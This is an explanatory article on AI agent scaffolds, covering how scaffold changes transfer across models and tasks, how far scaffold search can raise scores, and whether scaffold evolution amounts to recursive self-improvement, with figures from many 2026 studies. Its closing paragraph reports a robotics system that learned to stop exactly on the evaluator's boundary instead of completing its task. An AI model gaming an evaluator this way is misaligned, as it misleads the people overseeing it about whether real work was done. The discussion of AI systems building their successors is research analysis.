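An agent can get worse at its existing tasks when a company connects new software, even if the model stays the same. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) added tools, written skills or helper agents in three to six stages and retested the agent on earlier tasks. Everything those tasks needed remained available, but performance on them fell by 12.1% as tools were added, 13.8% with more skills and 46.4% with more helper agents. The model and its instructions had not changed, but it had more options to choose from.

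A larger choice of tools doesn't always hurt performance. On one set of office workflows, agents with the full tool catalogue passed 30.2% of tasks, compared with 26.0% for agents given only the tools each task was supposed to need. The agents with the full catalogue used almost three times as many tokens.

Lessons from an earlier stage can also mislead an agent later. On a second set of tasks, GEPA and Meta-Harness helped agents keep their old abilities, but GEPA scored −28.5% and Meta-Harness −11.1% on a relative measure of performance on newly introduced tasks. The agents passed only about one in eight of the 63 tasks in this set, so a few tasks could account for much of these negative scores. On the office workflows, both methods raised the overall pass rate.

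### How to run a fair transfer test

1. Freeze the evolved scaffold before choosing the new model or tasks. Allow only repairs that any user would make, such as removing a setting that the new service rejects, and report the score before and after.
2. Test the old and new models on both the old and new tasks. With all four combinations, a failure can be traced to the model, the tasks or the two together.
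3. Run three scaffolds in every combination, at a matched budget: the starting one, the evolved one and a strong hand-made one. The model developer's own agent and mini-swe-agent are reasonable candidates. Choose between them on separate practice tasks, so that the baseline doesn't benefit from a lucky pick.
4. Count the tasks that the evolved scaffold fixes and breaks, then run the starting scaffold twice to see how many results change by chance.
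5. Use enough tasks. On DeepSWE, three runs of 113 tasks gave a gain of 3.2 points an interval of about 5.6 points either way. It would take around 350 tasks for a gain of that size to stand out from zero.
6. If the evolved scaffold loses much of its gain, try a short new search with the new model and include its cost in the comparison.

Comparing a new design with a hand-made scaffold can reverse the decision to adopt the design. In Xia and colleagues' tests, TransHarness raised Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's DeepSWE score in the Qwen Code scaffold from 55.8% to 63.7%, their largest gain on that benchmark. But the same model scored 65.5% in mini-swe-agent, a hand-made scaffold, without any search.

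## Estimating how far scaffold changes can go

When a scaffold search stops producing gains, it may be failing to find better scaffolds, or it may have reached the limit of what the frozen model can do. More searching could help in the first case, but only a better model or more training would raise the model's limit. The published evidence rarely shows which has happened.

### The argument for a ceiling

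A scaffold can draw out what a model knows, combine several of its answers and check them, but the model still writes the answers and decides which tools to call. If it can't do a necessary step at all, rearranging the steps won't help. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put this argument formally. Let V*(W) be the best result that any scaffold could get from the weights W, V₀ the starting result, and ηₜ the gain in round t. Then

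η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V*(W) − V₀

If an agent starts at 40% and the ceiling is 70%, its total gain can't exceed 30 points, so the gains from successive changes must eventually shrink toward zero.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the weights set a ceiling, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say they haven't proved. The algebra also gives no way to calculate that ceiling, V*(W). Every benchmark score has a limit of 100%, so the argument matters in practice only if V*(W) is well below that.

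The case against a low ceiling is that a scaffold is a program, and programs can do things the model can't. A model that plays chess badly can pass each position to a chess engine. The model may even write the program itself. In Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash rewrote its scaffold for a set of grid puzzles and added a standard route-finding algorithm. The model then chose a target, and the code computed the route.

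There is no simple formal limit on what an agent can do if it can write any program. Even a weak model would eventually produce the right program, since it gives every text some small probability. But if one attempt in a million succeeds and each costs 10 cents, the first success would cost about $100,000 on average, and a checker would still have to recognise it. In practice, the limit depends on the budget and the checker as well as the model's weights.

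### What repeated attempts can add

Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The agent scores 83% with a perfect checker to pick out the success, but stays at 30% if it picks an attempt at random. If the wrong attempts agree with each other, a majority vote does even worse, because it succeeds only when at least three of the five attempts are right, which happens 16% of the time.

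Most real checkers fall between perfect and useless. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 20% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first answer that passes. The success rate is 64% with five attempts and only 68% with unlimited attempts, because the checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer before the agent produces a correct one. Beyond five attempts, improving the checker helps much more than adding attempts.

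Real attempts also tend to fail on the same tasks. In the Terminal-Bench comparison by Wang and colleagues, one attempt solved 67.6% of the tasks. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, five attempts together would have solved 99.6%. They solved only 82.0%, even counting a task as solved if any of the five passed its tests. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a similar overlap when they compared 30 runs of Claude agents on 55 bug-fixing tasks. At least one task went unsolved in all 30 runs. On 42% of the tasks, most runs failed, so a majority vote would have failed too.

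Retrying a task doesn't help if the model never solves it, but splitting the task into steps may. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then completes the whole job 0.6% of the time, or 3% if it gets five attempts. If the scaffold can check each step and allow up to five attempts at it, the chance of finishing rises to about 90%. If the model can never get a particular step right, a tool has to do that step instead.

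It takes many attempts to establish that a model can't solve a task. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five attempts in a row.

### Searches that level off

Published searches often make large gains early and small ones later. Zhou had DeepSeek V4 Flash rewrite its scaffold over five rounds for each of several text games. Its reasoning mode was on while it edited but off while it played. The largest gain usually came in the first round. The scores below are percentages of each game completed, averaged over new random starts.

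| Game | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 81.3 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| NetHack | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Zhou attributes the NetHack result to the limits of the model and to a lack of useful feedback. NetHack is very hard for other models too, and the best leaderboard score Zhou lists is 6.8%. But a low starting score doesn't reliably mean that scaffold changes can achieve little. The MiniHack score started almost as low and rose by 15 points, and the score on unseen puzzles from one of the grid sets rose from 3% to 98%. In NetHack, the search had almost no successes to learn from, so the result doesn't show that a better scaffold was impossible.

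*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an agent for digital avatars, where a developer approved each plan for changes. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 92.1% in the first round and to 92.6% in the second. The third and fourth rounds added rules for rare cases and made the agent worse on at least one of its two main measures, so the developers kept the second version.

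Sometimes the search stalls because the improver lacks information. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K3 improve scaffolds for smaller models that plan multi-day trips. With Qwen3.5-4B, the share of attempts that got stuck in loops or ran out of steps fell from 64% to 37%. The share that failed mainly because the plan was poor rose from 10% to 28%, because more attempts produced a plan. Kimi K3 could see how many plans were poor, but not a breakdown of the requirements they missed. Tian and colleagues supplied this breakdown in a search with another model but saw no clear gain.

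A shrinking gain can also be an ordinary feature of editing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that the amount of code being changed fell over the course of both 401 AI-assisted work sessions and 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools. They propose, but have not run, a better test that would keep the model fixed and add one capability at a time, such as running tests, searching code, or writing tools for later use. After each addition, the researchers would count the tasks the agent solved at least once in many attempts. A higher count would mean the scaffold was extending what the agent could do, not only helping it succeed sooner.

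### The spread between scaffolds on one model

Scaffolds seem to matter less for coding benchmarks than they used to. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified from different developers.

| Model | Lowest-scoring scaffold | Highest-scoring scaffold | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
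| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

The last row covers two models and three scaffolds, so it measures the decline only roughly. Still, the minimal mini-swe-agent scored 76.8% with Opus 4.5, four tasks out of 500 behind the much more elaborate OpenHands.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made a more careful comparison by also rerunning agents with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, and so did a rerun, while switching models changed the result on 26%. On most of the remaining tasks, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three scaffolds solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hard tasks.

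Some pairings of model and scaffold did much worse or better. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds, probably in part because it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode beat mini-swe-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the other tasks.

In other 2026 measurements, too, the model usually mattered more than the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in results and the scaffold 0.3%, while differences between tasks explained 32%. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), averaged over four groups of medical tasks, the model explained 58% of the variation, the scaffold 12%, the particular pairing of model and scaffold another 12%, and differences between repeated runs the remaining 18%.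 In one group, MedMemory, the scaffold mattered more than the model for the three main models.

An unsuitable scaffold can still greatly lower a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the HAL leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. These results are compatible with Liu and Han's, because theirs came from three scaffolds that already work well for coding.

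### Lower cost and greater ability

A better scaffold may solve the same tasks for less money. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, with no clear difference in the number of tasks solved. With Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest. A scaffold can also use more tokens and score lower. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using 3.9 million input tokens in one scaffold, and 52.1% using 256.9 million in another.

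When the budget is fixed, a more efficient scaffold can raise an agent's score by allowing more attempts. If each attempt uses a quarter as much of the budget, the agent can make four attempts instead of one. In the earlier example, that would raise the success rate from 30% to 76% with a perfect checker. AIDE², whose final agent used much shorter prompts, probably gained partly in this way. An agent that improves like this may still be unable to solve any task that was previously out of reach. Comparing the old and new scaffolds over many attempts per task would help separate gains in efficiency from new abilities.

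### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Developers can train a model to do something that its scaffold used to handle, such as checking its work before finishing. *DarwinX* (2026) calls the matching part of the scaffold "dead weight" once this happens. Liu and Han found signs of this with Claude Opus 5. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line, or using a year-old release of it each changed the result by at most one of the 45 hard tasks. Much of the early progress in SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine came from better editing tools, which now seem to make little difference to a leading model.

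However, a model also needs some skill to benefit from a scaffold. Tian and colleagues ran nine searches on the trip-planning tasks. In three, the plans produced with the starting scaffold averaged only 13 to 17 points out of 100, and the search brought no clear gain. In five others, where plans averaged at least 27 points, the overall score rose by 5 to 14 points, although the smallest gain could be noise. In the ninth, Gemma 4 12B already delivered a plan nearly every time and gained only 2 points. The searches helped most when the model could write a decent plan but often failed to deliver one.

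A poor scaffold can also make one model look weaker than another. In *Evo²*, GPT-5 mini scored 19% to 24% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with earlier search methods, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 42% to 45%. With the new search method and unchanged weights, both models scored about 48%, so GPT-5 mini's earlier low scores had come largely from its scaffolds.

It is unclear whether stronger models are generally less sensitive to their scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared models in seven scaffolds, and the answer depended on how it counted success. With a pass mark of 80%, the correlation between a model's strength and its variation across scaffolds was −0.73, meaning stronger models varied less. When only full marks counted, the correlation was +0.16.

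Individual scaffold features will probably keep losing value as models learn to do the same work without them, but scaffold changes may bring new gains on harder tasks. The large improvements on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came with strong models that had to learn unfamiliar games. Training also can't replace everything a scaffold does. It can teach a model to request a test, but something still has to run the test to get the result.

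### Changing the weights and the scaffold together

If training raises the score after a scaffold search has stalled, the weights were probably limiting that search. *SIA* (2026) starts updating the weights once the scaffold changes have converged. The clearest evidence comes from testing the old and new weights in both the old and new scaffolds.

*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma 4 12B as a customer-service agent. The model wrote new rules after studying failed conversations, and reinforcement learning then adjusted its weights. Tian and colleagues instead trained small Qwen models on the models' own best runs in the improved scaffold. The scores below are out of 100 and come from tasks that neither search used.

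| Model and task | Neither changed | New scaffold only | New weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, shop service | 72.6 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, airline service | 56.0 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trip planning | 16.4 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trip planning | 32.3 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, web tasks | 25.6 | 34.4 | 21.6 | 32.7 |

In the first three rows, training added 7 to 8 points to what the new scaffold had achieved, so the frozen weights were limiting those agents. In the last two rows, training added nothing measurable. That doesn't prove that Qwen3.5-9B had reached its limit, because its training data came from its own successful runs and may have contained little that was new to it. A different scaffold might also have reached the scores in the first three rows without training, since neither experiment spent the training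 budget on more scaffold search for comparison.

The new rules helped the customer-service agent solve more of the tasks it had previously failed than training did, but they were worse at preserving its existing successes. On tasks that the starting agent had failed four times out of four, the agent succeeded in 44% of shop attempts and 27% of airline attempts with the rules alone, compared with 25% and 5% with training alone. On tasks that the starting agent had always solved, the success rates were 87% and 93% with the rules alone, compared with 95% and 99% with training alone. The results for previously failed tasks come from only 8 shop tasks and 15 airline tasks. The starting scaffold had also made 14 of those 15 airline tasks harder by splitting the airline's policy into separate documents.

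For example, the baggage allowance appeared only in the document about new bookings, which an agent changing an existing booking often didn't open. The model wrote a rule to load both documents, and later copied the allowance into the document about changes. The model didn't learn the allowance in training because the new rules already supplied it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rules, the trained model failed all 28 baggage conversations in which it skipped the booking document.

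Training had a similar limit on the web tasks. Much of the gain during that search came from letting the model see its two most recent web pages instead of one. Training the model on successful runs with two pages didn't help when the old scaffold showed it only one.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, compared a system with frozen weights to one with trained weights on a geometry problem. The task was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Qwen3-8B could write solutions and edit its prompt and a faulty checker, while reinforcement learning updated its weights. With frozen weights, the system still repaired the checker, but its best valid score stalled at 0.0219. With training, it reached 0.0361, about 65% higher.

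The weights limited this small model, although the paper reports only one run of each kind. The model also trained on the problem used for its final score, so the gain may not carry over to other problems. On a related problem, packing circles into a square, the trained system only matched the record set by AlphaEvolve, a program search that Luo and colleagues group with methods that keep the model frozen. A search that stalls with an 8-billion-parameter model may still improve substantially with a stronger one.

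## Judging whether this is recursive self-improvement

A system can improve for many rounds without getting any better at making improvements. People use the term "recursive self-improvement" both for this and for systems that do get better at improving, and the leading AI companies don't agree on a definition. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some use it for any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others mean AI that improves models entirely on its own. In the looser sense, it has been happening for years, since programmers use one generation of models to help write the code behind the next.

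### Five claims and the evidence for each

It is easier to judge a system if the term is split into claims that an experiment can test. Chen and colleagues distinguish five.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A better agent | The final agent beats the starting one on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and an equal budget | A higher development score |
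| Gains that accumulate | Scores for each retained version on one fixed set of held-out tasks | A held-out test of the last version only |
| Gains that repeat | At least two full runs of the search, with a held-out test of each result | Repeated tests of one finished agent |
| A better improver | A later improver beats an earlier one from the same starting agent with the same budget | A better final agent, or a longer run |
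| Improver gains that grow | Several such comparisons, in which the gains from better improvers get larger, with the total cost | A few rounds of rising scores |

The claims are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but a system doesn't have to satisfy them in order. For example, an improver might get better while the agent's score barely rises because the agent has little left to gain. Only the last two claims are specifically about recursion. A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three, and many useful systems do no more than that.

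Many studies lack evidence for even the weaker claims. Of the 45 that claim that gains accumulate, 27 tested their systems across rounds, 4 only repeated the whole run, and 14 did neither.

### Why one run can't show that the improver got better

The agent and the improver both change during a run. If a later round brings a larger gain, the improver may have become more skilled, or the agent may have become easier to improve.

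Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents, A and B, that both score zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. Perhaps A lacks most of the code it needs, while B only writes its answers in the wrong format. A run that starts with A and later reaches B would produce two of these four results:

| | Gain on agent A | Gain on agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (not observed) |
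| Later improver | 0.1 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

The two improvers are equally good, although the later one seems eight times as effective. Comparing agents with equal scores doesn't solve the problem, since A and B both score zero.

If g(s, I) is the expected gain when improver I works on agent s, the improver's progress, measured on agent A, is

g(A, later improver) − g(A, earlier improver)

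The run never measures the first term. Repeating it doesn't help if each agent is always paired with the same improver, because the new runs fill in the same two cells. Chen and colleagues prove that the results would then look the same even if the choice of improver made no difference.

A swap test can help show whether a later improver is better at improving agents than an earlier one. Researchers freeze both improvers, give each a copy of the same starting agent and the same budget, and test the resulting agents on held-out tasks. Using several starting agents is better than using one, since the later improver might do better with some and worse with others. In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), where each agent edits itself, a later agent would have to edit a copy of the starting agent's code instead of its own.

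A more common experiment, used for DGM and SelfSearch, compares a run where the improver can change with one where it stays fixed. Because the two runs soon contain different agents, this tests only whether letting the improver change gives better results.

### How many studies have run a swap test

The census by Chen and colleagues covers 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 26 claim that the system became better at making improvements.

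| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, budget not stated as matched | 3 |
| Changing improver against a fixed one | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as with a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The new process did better in 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison, but few of these studies test the claim. The exact counts depend on some borderline judgments. Chen and colleagues classified the studies with the help of a language model, and their classification of the type of comparison matched an independent coder's in 81% of cases. The two classifications also differed in several cases on whether a paper had stated equal budgets.

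Of the four proper swap tests, MetaRSI's has the most informative result. STOP's result was mixed, because its improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In Sivia, a learned procedure for updating an agent's skills beat the initial procedure on the same skill. MASS also reports a better improver, but one model served as its agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its gains were in scores given by model judges, while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

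*Hyperagents* is not among the 26, but Chen and colleagues examined it separately and objected that its transfer experiment moved the task agent along with the improver. The 3 November version of *Hyperagents*, published after the census closed on 17 October, addresses this objection with the experiment that moved only the improver. That experiment is close to a swap test, except that the computation was not matched.

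### MetaRSI's swap test

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change its training data, its scaffold and its model's weights. A scheduler decides what to change next and can revise the instructions for making each kind of change. After each full round, a meta agent rewrites the scheduler's own instructions. The model being improved, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays all of these roles, so the system gets no help from a stronger model.

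The first round raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system. The original improver raised one copy's score by another 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2 points with the same budget. The updated improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by margins ranging from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.3 on AIME. Each figure is an average over five runs, which is more convincing than a single comparison, but 3.3 points on AIME's 60 problems is only two problems.

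Without the second copy, the improver would have seemed to get worse, since its gain fell from 10.9 points to 7.2. The gain fell because the system had less room to improve, and the swap test separates this effect from the improver's skill.

This is good evidence that the improver got better, but it comes from only one starting system. The rounds could also include training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of scaffold changes. Tan and colleagues continued both copies to a fifth round, by which point the copy with updates to its improver had gained 26.2 points in total and the copy without them had gained 20.7. The two copies were different systems by then, so the later rounds don't compare the improvers on the same system, as a swap test would. To show that the improver's gains were growing, the researchers would have to copy the system again after each round and compare successive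 improvers on those copies.

### A simple model of growth

Suppose the first round gains g points and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. The total is

g + gr + gr² + gr³ + …

which approaches g/(1 − r) when r is below 1. If the first round gains 10 points and r is 0.6, the gains are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 and so on, and the total approaches 25. At r = 0.9 it approaches 100. At r = 1 every round gains another 10 points, and above 1 the gains keep growing. A better improver can therefore raise r, and the final total, without producing runaway growth.

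MetaRSI fits this description. Updating the improver slowed the decline in gains but didn't stop it. With updates, the gain per round fell from 10.9 points in the first round to 1.4 in the fifth, so each round's gain averaged about 0.6 times the previous one. Without updates, the gain fell to 0.7 points by the fifth round, and the average ratio was about 0.5. If those ratios continued, the total gain would level off at about 28 points with updates and 21 without.

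Tan and colleagues also ran three rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with six leading models whose weights they couldn't change. The average gains were 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points, so each gain after the first was about 40% of the previous one. At that rate, the total gain would level off at about 12 points.

A benchmark score is a poor scale for this model because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose an agent starts at 40% and halves its failures in every round. Its score rises to 70%, 85% and 92.5%, gaining 30, 15 and 7.5 points. Each gain is half the previous one, so r is 0.5, even though every round cut failures by the same proportion. On a fixed benchmark, even a system whose improver was getting steadily better would eventually have r below 1.

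Steady improvement can also look like acceleration. If a job has ten steps and the agent's success rate on each step rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its success rate on the whole job rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Each gain on the whole job is more than three times the previous one, although the success rate on each step rises by a constant 10 percentage points.

For the six leading models, the 100% limit doesn't fully explain the decline. Their average score started at 80.0%, and the first round removed about 37% of the failures, the second 22% of those left, and the third 12%. The remaining tasks were probably harder, so these percentages don't directly measure the improver's skill. Measures without a fixed maximum, such as the length of the jobs an agent can finish, are better for studying growth, but a claim about the improver would still need swap tests.

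The model also measures gains per round, not per day. Suppose r is 0.6 and each round takes half as long as the last, starting at 10 days. The gain per day rises from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.44 points over the first three rounds, so progress accelerates, but the total gain still approaches a limit of 25 points, which it reaches by day 20. Someone who says that self-improvement is accelerating may mean only that the rounds are getting shorter.

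### The argument that it has begun

*Hyperagents* describes the earlier DGM as a practical example of recursive self-improvement in coding. Jenny Zhang led the work on both. The description assumes that a better programmer is also better at self-modification. The DGM's logs only partly support that assumption, and nobody ran a swap test.

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco use a broader definition, under which a loop is recursive if each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. AIDE² meets that definition even though the same outer agent wrote every change in the main run. They care about such loops because research tends to get more expensive as it gets harder, and an agent that achieves more with the same budget could offset some of that cost. AIDE²'s results on outside benchmarks support the claim that it found a more efficient research agent, but not the claim that it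 became better at finding such agents.

The best evidence for early recursive self-improvement comes from *Hyperagents* and MetaRSI. In both, a modified improver produced better results than its earlier version from the same starting point. In *Hyperagents*, the improver's skill also carried over to a new task. If "recursive" means only that a system has become better at making improvements, these results count as recursive self-improvement on a small scale.

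This argument doesn't account for how easy it was to beat the first improver in *Hyperagents*. AIDE²'s ignition test used a mature product as the baseline and found no clear difference. The argument also doesn't show whether a second improvement to the improver would help as much as the first.

### The argument that acceleration is unproven

*Hyperagents* now acknowledges how much of the system stayed fixed and that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

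Several surveys reach similar conclusions. Wu, Xu and colleagues find that some systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but that reliable acceleration remains unproven. Liu, Feng and colleagues point out that a system can keep producing better agents without changing its update strategy. They define the improver as everything that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. By that definition, even DGM-Hyperagents changed only part of its improver in the main experiments.

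In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed fall in the bounded group.

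If a fixed improver limits a system, adding a second improver to rewrite the first only moves the limit up a level. In MetaRSI, nothing revises the meta agent at the top. *Hyperagents* avoids an endless stack of levels by letting the improver edit itself, but the search procedure around it remains fixed.

No scaffold system has shown improver gains that grow over repeated swap tests, which is the strongest point on this side. But almost nobody has tried to measure this, so the lack of such results is only weak evidence that growing gains are impossible. Outsiders also can't see work that leading companies choose not to publish, as Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge.

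### Models that help to build their successors

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. This is a larger loop than scaffold editing because it includes training new weights. The paper says "We are not there yet", and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

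The strongest evidence for rapid progress comes from tasks where someone other than the agent has set the goal. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more useful than the 52-fold figure itself.

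The evidence that models can choose a good direction is weaker. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. A model judge preferred the suggestions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in the test, 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

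Anthropic argues that full autonomy isn't necessary for a large effect. Most progress in AI comes from trying something, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and models increasingly do that work. Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on the benefit. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90% of the work 50 times as fast, research as a whole runs about 8.5 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, research can't run more than 10 times as fast while people do the other 10% at their old speed. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

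A tenfold speed-up would be enormous, but it could happen only once. For it to compound, each new model would have to increase the speed-up, by doing its share of the work faster or by taking over more of what people still do. ABC News reports that by September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision. That figure measures how much work the company has handed over to Claude and doesn't show how much each model speeds up the development of the next.

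Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could do most of the work while people choose directions and judge results, or AI could build its successors alone. Anthropic thinks current trends lead to the second. Its case relies heavily on internal data about its own product, and the company leaves open whether current training methods can produce good research judgment.

### What people still supply

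In Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang says current systems fall short of genuine recursive self-improvement because people decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and because AI can't judge its own results well enough. The first reason doesn't apply to every scaffold system, since the improver in *Hyperagents* can choose what to edit in its own codebase. But people still choose the tasks, and so decide what counts as an improvement.

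Yang's second reason applies more widely. Tan and colleagues counted 55 improvement loops across 22 fields. In 53 of them, the field's work could be checked by running tests, matching known answers, using a simulation or reproducing a published result. They found none in history, philosophy, economics or clinical decision-making, although models can supply a good deal of information about these subjects. A loop for improving historical arguments would need a reliable way to tell which argument is better.

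People also choose the models and set the budgets, and in AIDE² they supplied the outer agent and the rule for keeping changes. Recursion is still possible under these conditions. An AI system can become better at making improvements while people set its goals, just as a scientist can become better at research while someone else provides the laboratory and the salary. A loop can also run for a week without human help while its improver stays the same, so autonomy and recursion need separate tests.

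Human work inside the loop is easier to overlook. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics system that accepted new skills only after several checks, including trials on fresh scenes. People repaired the scaffold about twice for every skill change the system accepted. The robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds, partly because it had learned to stop exactly on the boundary the evaluator used.
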